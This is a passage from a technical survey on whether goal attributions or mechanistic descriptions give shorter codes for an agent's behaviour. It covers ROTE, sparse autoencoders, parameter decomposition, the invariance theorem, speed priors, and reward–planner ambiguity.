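Jha and colleagues used two environments, Construction and Partnr. Construction is a grid with walls and colored blocks, where an agent has six possible actions. They wrote ten scripts for Construction agents, ranging from patrolling left and right to finding green blocks and carrying them to a corner, and recorded 100 runs of each. They also asked ten people to act out the scripts without seeing the code. Partnr is a household simulator in which agents run by language models do chores, and the task was to predict which of 19 tools an agent would use next.

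They compared ROTE with an imitator, a language model asked directly for the next action, and AutoToM, which infers goals. AutoToM has a language model propose what an agent might want and believe, then uses Bayesian inverse planning to find the most likely action. The table gives each method's accuracy using whichever of three language models worked best for it. The last column is calculated from the number of actions.

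| Behavior | Programs (ROTE) | Goals (AutoToM) | Direct prompting | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several steps ahead | 52.2% | 20.2% | 34.0% | 16.7% |
| People, several steps ahead | 32.9% | 15.6% | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Household agents, next tool | 53.7% | 5.0% | 33.3% | 5.3% |

ROTE also beat the imitator in both environments. To test ROTE in new situations, Jha and colleagues gave it 20 steps of a scripted agent's behavior, then moved the agent to a different map and had ROTE predict the agent's next ten actions. ROTE used the programs and weights it had already inferred. Its accuracy fell but was still significantly higher than any other method's.

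Mechanistic descriptions appear to beat goals easily here, but the results are weak evidence about how well goals predict behavior in general. AutoToM did about as well as random guessing on people and household agents, and with two of the three language models it scored exactly zero on every task. A reasonable goal should predict the behavior of an agent fetching green blocks much better than that, so the method probably failed to find or use good goals.

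Results from human predictors suggest the opposite. Jha and colleagues asked 25 people to predict the next five moves of the participants who had acted out the scripts. ROTE matched the predictors' overall accuracy. It did better than they did on repetitive patterns, such as moving in an L-shape, but worse on goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The predictors had seen three extra runs of each agent beforehand, which may have helped them.

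ROTE's programs are not always mechanistic descriptions. Python can express "find the shortest path to the nearest green block" as easily as "turn right at a wall", and some of the scripts did search for paths to a target. One program that ROTE inferred in Construction specifies no goal and just has the agent pick up any block it is standing on and otherwise move in a random free direction. But in the paper's main illustration, the winning program is a script for bringing toys to chairs. To find out whether the mechanistic programs alone would have won, someone would have to sort the programs by whether they specify a goal.

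The results also don't show which description is shorter. Under the uniform baseline, twenty moves with six possible actions take only 52 bits, while the Construction program just mentioned is 66 lines long. Counted in characters, the program is hundreds of times longer than the record it describes. ROTE uses a more generous count, in which a program's prior probability is the product of the probabilities that the language model gives to its tokens. But those probabilities are conditioned on the agent's moves. A receiver would need the moves to decode the program, so adding the program's bits to the correction bits doesn't give a valid code length for the moves.

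Jha and colleagues found that shorter programs were associated with higher accuracy, even though the likelihood calculation didn't directly reward short programs. Programs also save computation, because once ROTE has inferred them it can run them for many future steps, whereas AutoToM has to query a language model again for each step.

### Describing activations in fewer bits

ROTE's programs reproduce a system's behavior but need not resemble the process that generates it. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, aims to describe that process. One common form of description is a *circuit*, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as a part of the network's computational graph. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges show how information flows between them. Measuring a circuit's length in bits first requires deciding what its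 parts are.

Sparse autoencoders supply one kind of part. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations in one layer of a model as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Researchers usually judge it by how accurately it reconstructs the activations and how few features it uses. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed judging it by description length instead. If $L_0$ features are active out of a dictionary of $D$, and stating how active each one is takes $B$ bits, the activations take at most about

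$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. For one layer of GPT-2, an autoencoder with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at the same precision would take 5,376, though this comparison flatters the autoencoder, which captures only 93% of the variance.

The formula also penalizes extreme sparsity. At the limit, a dictionary is a lookup table with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so each text activates only one feature. This dictionary would rank first on sparsity alone. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for it, but they seem to have multiplied $B$ by $\log_2 D$ where their formula adds them. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the ordinary autoencoder needs.

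In experiments on MNIST, the shortest description used features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser autoencoders learned whole digits, and denser ones learned small fragments. Minimizing description length also limits *feature splitting*, where an autoencoder learns a separate feature for a combination of two others. Splitting always reduces the number of active features, but it reduces the number of bits only if the two features occur together often enough. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) counts this as an improvement on sparsity, but notes that it is still unclear how to make sure the features are causally relevant to what the model does.

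These counts leave out the dictionary. At 7 bits per number, 25,000 features of 768 numbers each take 134 million bits, and using the dictionary saves that many bits after about 34,000 tokens. More importantly, the record consists of activations, so someone who received it would still need the rest of the network to predict what the model writes.

### Decomposing the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, looked for mechanisms in the weights themselves. Their method splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original. It trains them so that few components are needed for any one input and each is as simple as possible. They measure simplicity by *rank*: a rank-one matrix reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output. For an input $x$, the description length is

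$$L(x) = \sum_{c \text{ active on } x} \Big(\log_2 C + \alpha \sum_l \operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big),$$

where $C$ is the number of components, $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ in weight matrix $l$, and α is the number of bits of precision for each strength.

The formula determines when two parts belong to one mechanism. With 1,024 components and α = 8, two separate rank-one components take 18 bits each, or 36 when both are active. A single component that merges them takes 26 bits. Merging saves 10 bits on every input that uses both parts and adds 8 on every input that uses only one. A higher α makes merging less worthwhile, and at α = 0 the whole network becomes a single component. The number of mechanisms in a network thus depends partly on the analyst's choice of α.

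Braun and colleagues tested this on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. In one, 50 neurons computed 100 simple functions, and the method found a component for each function. They had to train with approximations because rank and the number of active components don't change smoothly enough for gradient descent.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a successor method to a small language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its weight matrices, except those that convert tokens to activations and back, into 9,972 working rank-one subcomponents. On average, only 205 of these matter at any position in a text. Keeping only those raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, the level the original had reached after about 12% of its training.

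Bushnaq and colleagues also explain how a decomposition can look perfect while revealing nothing about the network. Someone could invent a separate component for each training input, fitted to give the right output there, and add one more to make the sum come out right. Each input would need only one component, but the result would be a lookup table. To exclude such cases, they require the output to stay nearly the same whichever unneeded subcomponents are removed. Their decomposition meets this requirement only partly, since a long enough search still finds removals that severely degrade the output.

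Naming 205 subcomponents out of 9,972 takes about 2,700 bits per position, while specifying the next token directly from the model's vocabulary of 50,277 takes 15.6 bits. The list of subcomponents is therefore far too long to compress behavior, but Bushnaq and colleagues are trying to describe the computation. They treat the length of the weights used as only a proxy for the computation's simplicity, which they have no general way to measure.

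*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-part code to explanations of networks in general. It proposes finding the least complex explanation whose errors stay below a chosen limit, and accepts that complexity depends on who is interpreting the model. It also requires an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component does. A goal description can't meet that requirement, even if it predicts every output, because it doesn't describe components.

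### Proofs and verified programs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) measures an explanation by how much it shortens a proof of a model's accuracy. The paper studies 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which they do with 99.92% accuracy on average. Each model has a single attention head, which gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Running a model on all 16.8 million inputs would prove its accuracy, but understanding this mechanism allows a shorter proof.

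| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Use the division into circuits | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because they have to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Small unexplained errors add up quickly in larger networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build such proofs automatically from a *crosscoder*, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers many layers at once. But for a full language model, the errors are still too large for the proof to guarantee anything useful.

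In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) combined circuits with programs, replacing attention heads in a GPT-2-sized model with short programs in a restricted language. An automatic solver then checked the result on a fixed set of inputs. The descriptions for two nearly identical tasks differed greatly in length. Matching quotation marks took a circuit with three connections, while matching brackets exactly took all 144 heads. The solver checked an adjusted copy of the model, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the original.

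Circuits and goals are hard to compare on length because the researcher first has to decide what the descriptions must predict. For the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, the rule "output the largest number" predicts answers so well that corrections take about 0.014 bits per answer, against 6 bits for random guessing. That rule is a mechanistic description, since it gives the output from the input without naming a goal, and an account of the attention head could hardly predict the answers better. The account becomes worth its extra length if the descriptions must also predict the network's internal states, or its answers after someone has removed a part, neither of which a goal description predicts.

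None of these interpretability projects compared its mechanistic description with a goal description of the same behavior. They had little reason to, since the networks they tested computed simple functions, predicted text or matched brackets. Among the work on mechanistic rivals covered here, only Jha and colleagues directly compared a rival with inferred goals, and they measured accuracy instead of code length.

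## How the reference machine affects the verdict

The choice of reference machine, or description language, can determine whether a goal description or a mechanistic one is shorter. One language might have a short expression for "take the shortest path to", while another needs many lines of instructions. Mathematicians have proved a limit on how much the choice can matter, and have looked for but not found a language that favors neither kind of description.

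### The invariance theorem

Suppose $U$ and $V$ are universal languages, which means that each can run any program, including an interpreter for the other. Let $K_U(s)$ be the length of the shortest program in $U$ that prints the string $s$, and let $K_U(V)$ be the length of the shortest interpreter for $V$ written in $U$. The *invariance theorem* states that

$$K_U(s) \le K_U(V) + K_V(s).$$

This holds because putting the interpreter in front of the shortest $V$ program for $s$ gives a $U$ program that prints $s$. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on $s$, so the shortest program lengths in the two languages differ by at most a constant, even for very long records.

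The constant can be enormous. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives the example of a string of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has no short program in an ordinary language. Someone could define a second language in which the program "0" prints that string and "1" followed by any ordinary program runs that program. This language is also universal, but the million tosses take one bit in it and everything else takes one bit more than before. The same could be done with the weights of a neural network, which would make the network's complete mechanistic description one bit long.

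Switching from $V$ to $U$ can lengthen the goal description by up to the length of one interpreter, $K_U(V)$, and shorten the mechanistic description by up to the length of the other, $K_V(U)$, so the difference between them can change by the sum of the two. If each interpreter takes 200 bits, a description that is more than 400 bits shorter in one language is also shorter in the other, but a smaller difference could reverse. The theorem doesn't limit the length of the interpreters or favor any language. It applies to the shortest program, whether or not that program names a goal.

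### A goal with a planner is also a program

Together, a goal, an environment and a rule for pursuing the goal make up a program that reads the situation, plans, and returns a probability for each action. If every program counts as a mechanistic description, then so does this one. Let $c$ be the number of bits needed to state the planner and anything else that the goal description gets for free, such as a map. The shortest mechanistic description then satisfies

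$$L(M) \le L(G) + c.$$

The program makes the same predictions as the goal, so it needs the same corrections. The description using the goal can therefore be at most $c$ bits shorter, however long the record is. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their general theory. If the device mixture includes all programs and ignores running time, it includes an interpreter for agents, so describing an agent as a device takes at most as many extra bits as the interpreter's length.

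A mechanistic description can't be shorter than a goal description by more than a constant either, because any program can be turned into the goal "do what this program does". A forum post, *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, accepts this limit but denies that the reverse holds. It defines an agent's *telos* as the complexity of its behavior minus the complexity of the simplest utility function that the behavior maximizes. (The complexity of the utility function includes the bits needed to pick out the behavior from others that do equally well, so a utility function that is always zero doesn't raise the telos.) The post's example of high telos is an AI that makes as many paperclips as possible. Its behavior is very complex, but specifying its goal takes little more than a program that recognizes paperclips.

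Telos has no upper limit in the post because its ideal planner, like Kosoy's unbounded score, relies on the uncomputable Solomonoff prior. But a buildable paperclip maker would use a computable planner, so a program no longer than the planner, goal and initial knowledge combined could produce its behavior, however complicated the behavior looked. The goal's advantage can exceed that combined length only if the comparison treats some programs differently from others.

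### Charging for computation

One option is to charge programs for their running time. The *Kt cost* of a program is its length plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes, so running for a million steps adds about 20 bits. A *speed prior* gives slow programs less weight. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define one as

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

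where the sum runs over the programs $p$ that print $x$, $|p|$ is a program's length and $t(p,x)$ is its running time. All the strings that take more than $t$ steps to compute share a total probability of at most $1/t$.

In the earlier example of 25 moves, a planner that tries every sequence of moves has $4^{25}$ to check, which adds at least 50 bits, the same number the uniform baseline uses to list the moves. A planner that works outward from the target and visits each of the 900 cells once might take about 4,000 steps, which adds 12 bits.

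Filan and colleagues proved that their prior still predicts well. If a program can compute a deterministic sequence in polynomial time, the number of prediction errors grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length. Calculating the prior is impractical because their method takes doubly exponential time.

Adding the logarithm of running time to a program's length also weakens the invariance theorem. If one machine needs $t^2$ steps to simulate $t$ steps of another, the added term doubles from $\log t$ to $2 \log t$, so the difference between the machines grows with the running time. More importantly for goals, the time a device spends planning now counts toward its complexity.

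In the theory of Orseau and colleagues, however, penalizing computation favors goals only because the penalty excludes the agents' planning. Agents can use, without penalty, the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of an action from the values of the actions that can follow it. If the penalty also covered planning time, it would be the same for a goal and the equivalent program, and the goal could again have only a constant advantage.

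The exemption creates a loophole, because any slow device can be redescribed as an agent whose goal is to act like that device, and its computation is then no longer penalized. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent. As a possible correction, they suggest counting the goal's length twice, by giving a utility function $u$ of length $\ell(u)$ the prior weight $2^{-2\ell(u)}$ instead of $2^{-\ell(u)}$.

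Whether this is enough depends on which speed prior the devices have. The original one, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, already counts length twice. Filan and colleagues showed that it equals the sum of $2^{-2|p|}/t(p,x)$, up to a constant factor. Suppose a device takes 60 bits to state and the words "act like this device" add 10. The copying goal then takes 70 bits if its length counts once and 140 if it counts twice. Ignoring the constant factor, it beats the device at these running times:

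| Speed prior for devices | Device's cost in bits | Goal's length counts once | Goal's length counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length counts once | $60 + \log_2 t$ | After about 1,000 steps | After $2^{80}$ steps |
| Length counts twice (Schmidhuber) | $120 + \log_2 t$ | Always | After about 1 million steps |

With the newer prior, the correction closes the loophole in practice. With Schmidhuber's prior it only delays the problem, because $t$ is the time needed to produce the whole record, and a long record can easily take a million steps. The correction also doesn't track how much planning a goal requires. It adds only a few bits to a short goal such as winning at chess, which takes an enormous amount of planning, but adds many to a long list of preferences even if the list requires no planning.

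### Restricting the mechanisms or sharing the planner

Another option is to exclude planners from the mechanistic descriptions. Orseau and colleagues did this in their experiments by allowing only reactive devices. No such device can plan a route around a wall, so the goal attribution's advantage can keep growing as the record of behavior gets longer. But the result shows only that the goal attribution compresses behavior better than descriptions of reactive devices do.

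Defining a mechanistic description as one that names no goal also excludes planners, and it allows a wider range of rival descriptions. But it isn't always obvious whether a program names a goal. A program might search for the shortest path to a pair of coordinates without labeling them as a target, and a network's weights could do a similar search without containing anything that looks like a list of instructions.

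Descriptions of several systems can also share one planner. Suppose the planner takes 400 bits to state, each system's goal takes 20, and a reactive rule that predicts a system equally well takes 60. For a single system, the goal description takes 420 bits, compared with 60 for the reactive rule. For $n$ systems, the totals are $400 + 20n$ and $60n$, so the goal descriptions are shorter in total when there are more than ten systems. The same can happen with one system in many environments, if each environment needs a new reactive rule.

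Including a planner in the library makes sense because many predictions can share it, but that doesn't settle whether goal attributions compress better than mechanistic descriptions. Reactive rules may also share parts, which should likewise be counted only once. And someone who counts every program as mechanistic can add the planner to their own library, so that each system takes 20 bits whether its description is labeled goal-based or mechanistic.

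### Two machines

A comparison of code lengths has a fixed part and a part that grows. Let $e_G$ and $e_M$ be the average number of correction bits per step under the goal and the mechanism. After $T$ steps, the goal's lead is

$$D(T) = \big[L(M) - L(G)\big] + T\,(e_M - e_G).$$

The reference machine affects only the bracket. With the numbers above, suppose the goal now predicts better than the reactive rule, saving 0.4 bits per step. The goal takes 20 bits on a machine with planning built in and 420 on a machine without it, while the rule takes 60 on both.

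| Steps | Goal's lead with planning built in (bits) | Goal's lead without it (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | −360 |
| 100 | 80 | −320 |
| 900 | 400 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 840 | 440 |

On the second machine, the rule gives the shorter total description until step 900, when the goal's accumulated savings equal its initial 360-bit disadvantage. Before then, two analysts using different machines can reach opposite conclusions from the same record, each with near certainty. At 100 steps, the odds are $2^{80}$ to 1 for the goal on the first machine and $2^{320}$ to 1 for the rule on the second. If the goal saved only 0.01 bits per step, the rule would stay ahead on the second machine for 36,000 steps.

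If both descriptions predict equally well, the leads stay at 40 and −360 bits no matter how much data is added. This case is more common than it may seem, because every goal with a computable planner has an equivalent program that runs the planner on that goal and makes identical predictions. If such programs are allowed as mechanistic descriptions, the growing part can never favor the goal over the best mechanism in the long run. Only the fixed part, which the machine determines, can favor the goal.

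### The search for a neutral machine

Müller tried to remove this dependence by giving each universal computer a probability. Computers like the one with a million coin tosses built in seem unnatural and are hard for other computers to emulate. Feeding a computer one bit of input turns it into another computer, the one that reads the rest of the input. Müller therefore imagined choosing the bits by coin toss, which produces a random walk from one universal computer to the next. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each computer would measure how natural that computer is.

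A random walk among all universal computers has no stable distribution. Müller constructed an endless series of computers in which the probability of each turning into the next approaches 1, so a walk that enters at the start has at least a 28% chance of never leaving. Some restricted sets of computers do have a stable distribution, but none of these sets is uniquely natural, because relabeling the outputs of all its computers gives another equally natural set.

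Müller's example of relabeling is a box of gas, whose state can be recorded with either the positions or the velocities first. Behavior can be relabeled too. One analyst might record a move as "up", and another as "closer to the marked cell". Anyone with the map can translate between the two records, but the rule "repeat the last move" is simpler in the first, while "always move closer" is simpler in the second. Müller argues that any attempt to remove the constants will face this ambiguity, but the proofs cover only the random walk.

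A bad choice of machine does limited harm to prediction. When a Solomonoff predictor forecasts a deterministic sequence, changing the machine changes the bound on its errors by only a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this guarantee does not extend to decisions. For any computable policy, they constructed a universal machine on which AIXI, the idealized agent mentioned earlier, follows that policy as long as it expects more than some small reward ε from doing so. The machine gives a high prior probability to a world where any departure from the policy means zero reward forever. The agent never departs from the policy, so it never learns otherwise. With another choice of machine, doing nothing scores close to the maximum on a standard measure of intelligence.

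The choice of reference machine matters for any goal description that includes the system's beliefs, because a machine can be rigged to make almost any behavior look like the rational pursuit of a simple goal. An ordinary machine needs an interpreter containing a full description of the policy to emulate the rigged one, while the rigged machine can emulate the ordinary one with about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, or ten if ε is one in a thousand. Leike and Hutter point out that requiring short interpreters in both directions only moves the choice to the machine used to measure the interpreters.

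### Frame-dependence

David Abel and colleagues make a broader argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They hold that nobody can decide whether a system is an agent without a *reference frame*, which consists of four commitments:

- a boundary between the system and its surroundings
- a set of causal variables, or something similar, for deciding whether the system is the source of its actions
- a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones
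- a choice of which changes in behavior count as adapting

The third commitment is closest to the choice of a reference machine. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. A utility function that is always zero fits every system. Measuring code length shows that some of these goals give no advantage. The zero function predicts no better than random guessing, and the thermostat's goal is no shorter than the rule "always output 20". But choosing to measure code length is itself a commitment of the third kind.

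The choice of system boundary can matter more than the choice of reference machine, because its effect on the comparison can grow with every move, unlike the effect of changing the reference machine. Abel and colleagues mention a learning system whose random number generator could lie on either side of the boundary. Suppose a system uses such a generator to move toward a target 80% of the time. If the generator is inside the boundary, a goal and a reactive rule both need about 0.72 correction bits per move. If it is outside, its numbers are inputs, and a rule that uses them can predict every move exactly, while a soft-optimal policy that ignores them still needs 0.72 bits per move.

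Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later work. They also leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be one basis. Their argument shows that a verdict requires choices, but not that every reasonable choice would give a different verdict. If a goal attribution is 10,000 bits shorter than the mechanistic description on one machine, it will also be shorter on any other machine for which the interpreters between the two machines, in both directions, total less than 10,000 bits.

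### The observer's own machine

One could reply that real observers don't choose their machine freely, because they already know certain things and can do only so much computation. Orseau and colleagues mention a prior that depends on both. People routinely predict each other by working out what they would do in the other person's place, so they already have a planner and don't need to include one in the description. For them, as for Dennett's chess player, the machine with planning built in is the sensible choice.

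The reply works well against contrived machines, since nobody already knows a million arbitrary coin tosses. It is less helpful when reasonable observers know different things. A developer who has a model's weights can predict its outputs by running it. Because the weights count as background knowledge, the description "run the model" takes almost no bits and needs hardly any corrections. On the developer's machine, a goal attribution could almost never be the shorter description. It would still be useful when the developer can't run the model in the situation of interest, or can't afford to, but code length doesn't account for those limits.

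An observer's reference machine also changes as the observer learns. Someone who has just worked out a system's circuits can describe its mechanism more briefly, even though the system hasn't changed, so the verdict depends partly on the observer. That is acceptable when choosing which description this person should use, but not when deciding whether the system has a goal.

### What takes the machine's place in each measure

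None of the three measures described earlier specifies a single reference machine, but each involves choices that have the same effect. In the agent-device test, these choices are the 24 contexts available to a device, the list of four equally weighted goals, and the omission of the map and planner from the agent's description length. The largest lead for an agent in the experiments was 34.2 nats, or about 49 bits. At eight bits per character, about six characters of planner code would cancel that lead. The test also leaves out the bits needed to specify the device's contexts and learning formula, so a full count would lengthen both descriptions, though the map and planner would probably add more bits.

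Maximum entropy goal-directedness has no fixed part, because it doesn't count the length of the goal. The analyst chooses the causal variables, the family of utility functions, the soft-optimal policies and the uniform baseline. The measure can use any goal in the family without a penalty for complexity, but it can't use goals outside the family. MacDermott and colleagues contrast their measure with an older method of inverse reinforcement learning that can find only weighted sums of chosen features. This difference can decide the verdict. Suppose a system can take neither, either or both of two keys, and always takes exactly one, choosing each key half the time. A utility function that rewards having exactly one key scores 0.69 nats. If the family contains only weighted sums of "has the first key" and "has the second key", the best score is zero, because no such sum ranks both one-key outcomes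 above the other two outcomes.

The counting score depends on the distribution over policies and on the language used to measure the goal. Kosoy's version also lets the analyst choose the language of the system's beliefs, but counts the bits needed to state that choice. Rigged beliefs like those Leike and Hutter construct would therefore take about as many bits to state as the policy they favor, provided that the outer machine isn't rigged too.

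Building a planner into the reference machine lowers this score, although it favors the goal attribution in a comparison of code lengths. As with AlphaGo's policy network, a planner that serves the goal at least as well as the system does limits the score to about the planner's length. The score can therefore reach about 400 on the machine where the planner takes 400 bits, but it is close to zero on the machine with planning built in, even though that machine gives the goal its shortest description.

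## Many goals fit the same behaviour

Any behavior maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly that behavior, so calling something a utility maximizer doesn't rule out any behavior. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this fact to question a common argument that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. The argument relies on theorems showing that anyone with consistent preferences acts as if maximizing expected utility. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates Shah's reply with a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature is a perfect utility maximizer if its utility function returns 1 for exactly the twitches it makes.

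*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this, but replies that modeling an object as a maximizer is only sometimes a good idea. When it is, the object's behavior will seem goal-directed, at least to the person modeling it. Code length is one way to make "a good idea" precise, and a function that just lists the twitches doesn't shorten the description. We still have to choose between goals when several compress the behavior, which is harder if the system might be pursuing its goal badly.

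### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem for people, who make systematic mistakes. They split a person's behavior into a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each state, and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits a person with policy $\pi$ if

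$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Any reward function fits any policy $\pi$, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs $\pi$. This is true even if the observer already knows the whole policy and the environment, so watching longer can't help.

In their poker example, Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds both of the remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

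An observer might hope that the simplest pair is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann list three *degenerate* pairs that fit every policy:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and outputs $\pi$ | Zero everywhere | A mechanistic description with an unused goal attached |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action $\pi$ would take, 0 for the rest | The trivial utility function |
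| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action $\pi$ would take, 0 for the rest | The trivial utility function with both signs reversed |

These pairs are always close to the simplest. Take any pair $(p, R)$ that fits. Running $p$ on $R$ produces $\pi$, so a few extra bits turn a description of the pair into a description of the policy. A few more bits then turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. If $c$ is the total number of extra bits,

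$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(p, R) + c.$$

A language could be chosen to make $c$ enormous, so Armstrong and Mindermann limit the claim to languages that can express these basic operations in short programs.

Reversing both the planner and the reward gives another pair that fits. Let $-p$ be the planner that maps any reward function to the policy $p$ would produce for its negative. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. For example, a mouse that maximizes its expected reward and gets +1 for reaching the cheese behaves exactly like a mouse that minimizes its expected reward and gets −1 for reaching it. In a language that has words for both "maximize" and "minimize", the two descriptions are equally long. Maximum entropy goal-directedness has the same symmetry, since multiplying the utility function by a negative number doesn't change the score.

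Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a pair that people would find reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of such behavior is bias and how much is preference. People disagree about this, both within and between cultures, and some change their minds when they hear an argument, so the answers seem to require bits that the policy doesn't contain. The argument is plausible for people, but Armstrong and Mindermann say that it is mostly qualitative.

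It need not hold for simpler systems. Suppose a program consists of a 400-bit planner and a 20-bit goal, and no shorter program behaves the same way. The real pair takes about 420 bits, and the degenerate pairs take the same, give or take $c$. Simplicity doesn't count against the real pair here, but it doesn't clearly favor it. If $c$ is 10 bits, a simplicity prior could still give odds of about a thousand to one between the real pair and a degenerate one. The reversed pair is harder to exclude because it may add no bits.

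Other ways of measuring simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time doesn't help, because a planner that ignores its reward takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity allows the first degenerate pair, and limiting only the planner's allows the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't solve the problem either, because a pair could meet this requirement by using the first trick in half of the states and the second in the other half.

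### What a fixed planner can still test

The theorem implies that an analyst cannot find a system's goal just by looking for the simplest planner and reward that fit its behavior. The analyst can still test a particular goal with a particular planner. Deciding in advance to use a soft-optimal policy with a positive β rules out the planner that ignores its reward, and "get the cheese" and "avoid the cheese" then make opposite predictions. The trivial reward function still fits, but it saves essentially nothing over a mechanistic description.

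The choice of planner is an assumption that doesn't come from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, and argue that people must share some of them, since they often agree about what others want. A wrong assumption can make a flaw in planning look like a preference. For example, if a system always takes a detour because it searches badly, a method that assumes good planning may conclude that the system values something along the way. A positive result shows that a goal and a planner together predict the behavior well, but a different goal paired with a different planner could predict it equally well.

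### One machine, several interpretations

Beliefs add another source of ambiguity. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may not want it, or may be wrong about where it is. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, set out conditions for attributing both beliefs and a goal to a machine. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden.) Under these conditions, an interpretation must be consistent with the machine's internal workings, but it need not predict better than a mechanistic description.

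Their machines move to a new internal state after each input, and the internal state determines the output. An interpretation describes an imaginary world with hidden states and rewards, and matches each internal state to a belief about which hidden state the world is in. It has to meet two conditions:

- When an input changes the machine's internal state, the new belief must be what Bayes' rule gives from the old belief and the input.
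- The output must be the action with the highest expected total reward under the current belief.

The imaginary world doesn't have to resemble the real one, so a machine can have consistent but false beliefs. The machine also never observes the rewards.

Biehl and Virgo take an example from a 1978 paper by Edward Sondik. The machine's internal state is a number $m$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of the first of two hidden states. The machine takes action 1 if $m$ is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. If $m$ is 0 and the machine receives input 1, $m$ becomes 0.25. Bayes' rule gives the same value. When $m$ is 0, the second hidden state is certain, and after action 1 each state has a probability of one half. Input 1 has a probability of 0.2 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, so the new probability of the first state is $0.1/(0.1+0.3) = 0.25$.

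The second condition appears to fail because of a sign error. The listed rewards are 4 in the first hidden state and −4 in the second for action 1, and 0 and −3 for action 2. In this imaginary world, the machine would earn about −1.7 per step on average, but always taking action 1 would earn about −0.9, so the machine is not maximizing these numbers. Its behavior makes sense if they are costs to minimize, and Sondik's title mentions "discounted costs". Changing the sign of the numbers makes the interpretation work without changing the machine or its beliefs.

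McGregor and colleagues consider only a system's inputs and outputs. In their interpretations, the system's goal is to succeed at least once. One action can therefore fit very different beliefs. Suppose a system's first move either succeeds and leads to situation X, or fails and leads to situation Y, and the system can't tell which. Succeeding on the next move takes action A in X and action B in Y. Even if X is 90% likely, the system should choose B, because in X it has already succeeded. An observer who sees it choose B could conclude that it is sure it is in Y, or that it thinks it is probably in X and wants to succeed at least once.

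McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that, without limits on what the system can do, a behavior can be the only optimal one for some goal and environment if and only if it is deterministic. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal, so is each of them. A goal pursued perfectly therefore can't fully determine the behavior of a system that acts at random, which is one reason to use soft-optimal policies. Memory limits allow exceptions. For example, a driver who can't remember whether the next exit is the first or the second may do best by turning off at random.

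McGregor and colleagues' framework allows many interpretations of one system, which they see as a strength, though they list the lack of a way to tell which interpretation is better as a limitation. Code length could rank the interpretations, but those that predict the same behavior differ only in the number of bits needed to state them, and that number depends on the reference machine.

### Environments where the descriptions disagree

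Two descriptions that fit the same behavior in one environment may predict different behavior in another. For a system that finds its way out of any maze, a table of its moves grows with the maze, and so does a reward function that scores each of those moves. But a reward function that gives 1 at the exit and a small penalty everywhere else stays the same length, as long as the description can refer to a map. We can therefore identify goals that just list the system's moves by fitting a description to one maze and applying it to a larger one.

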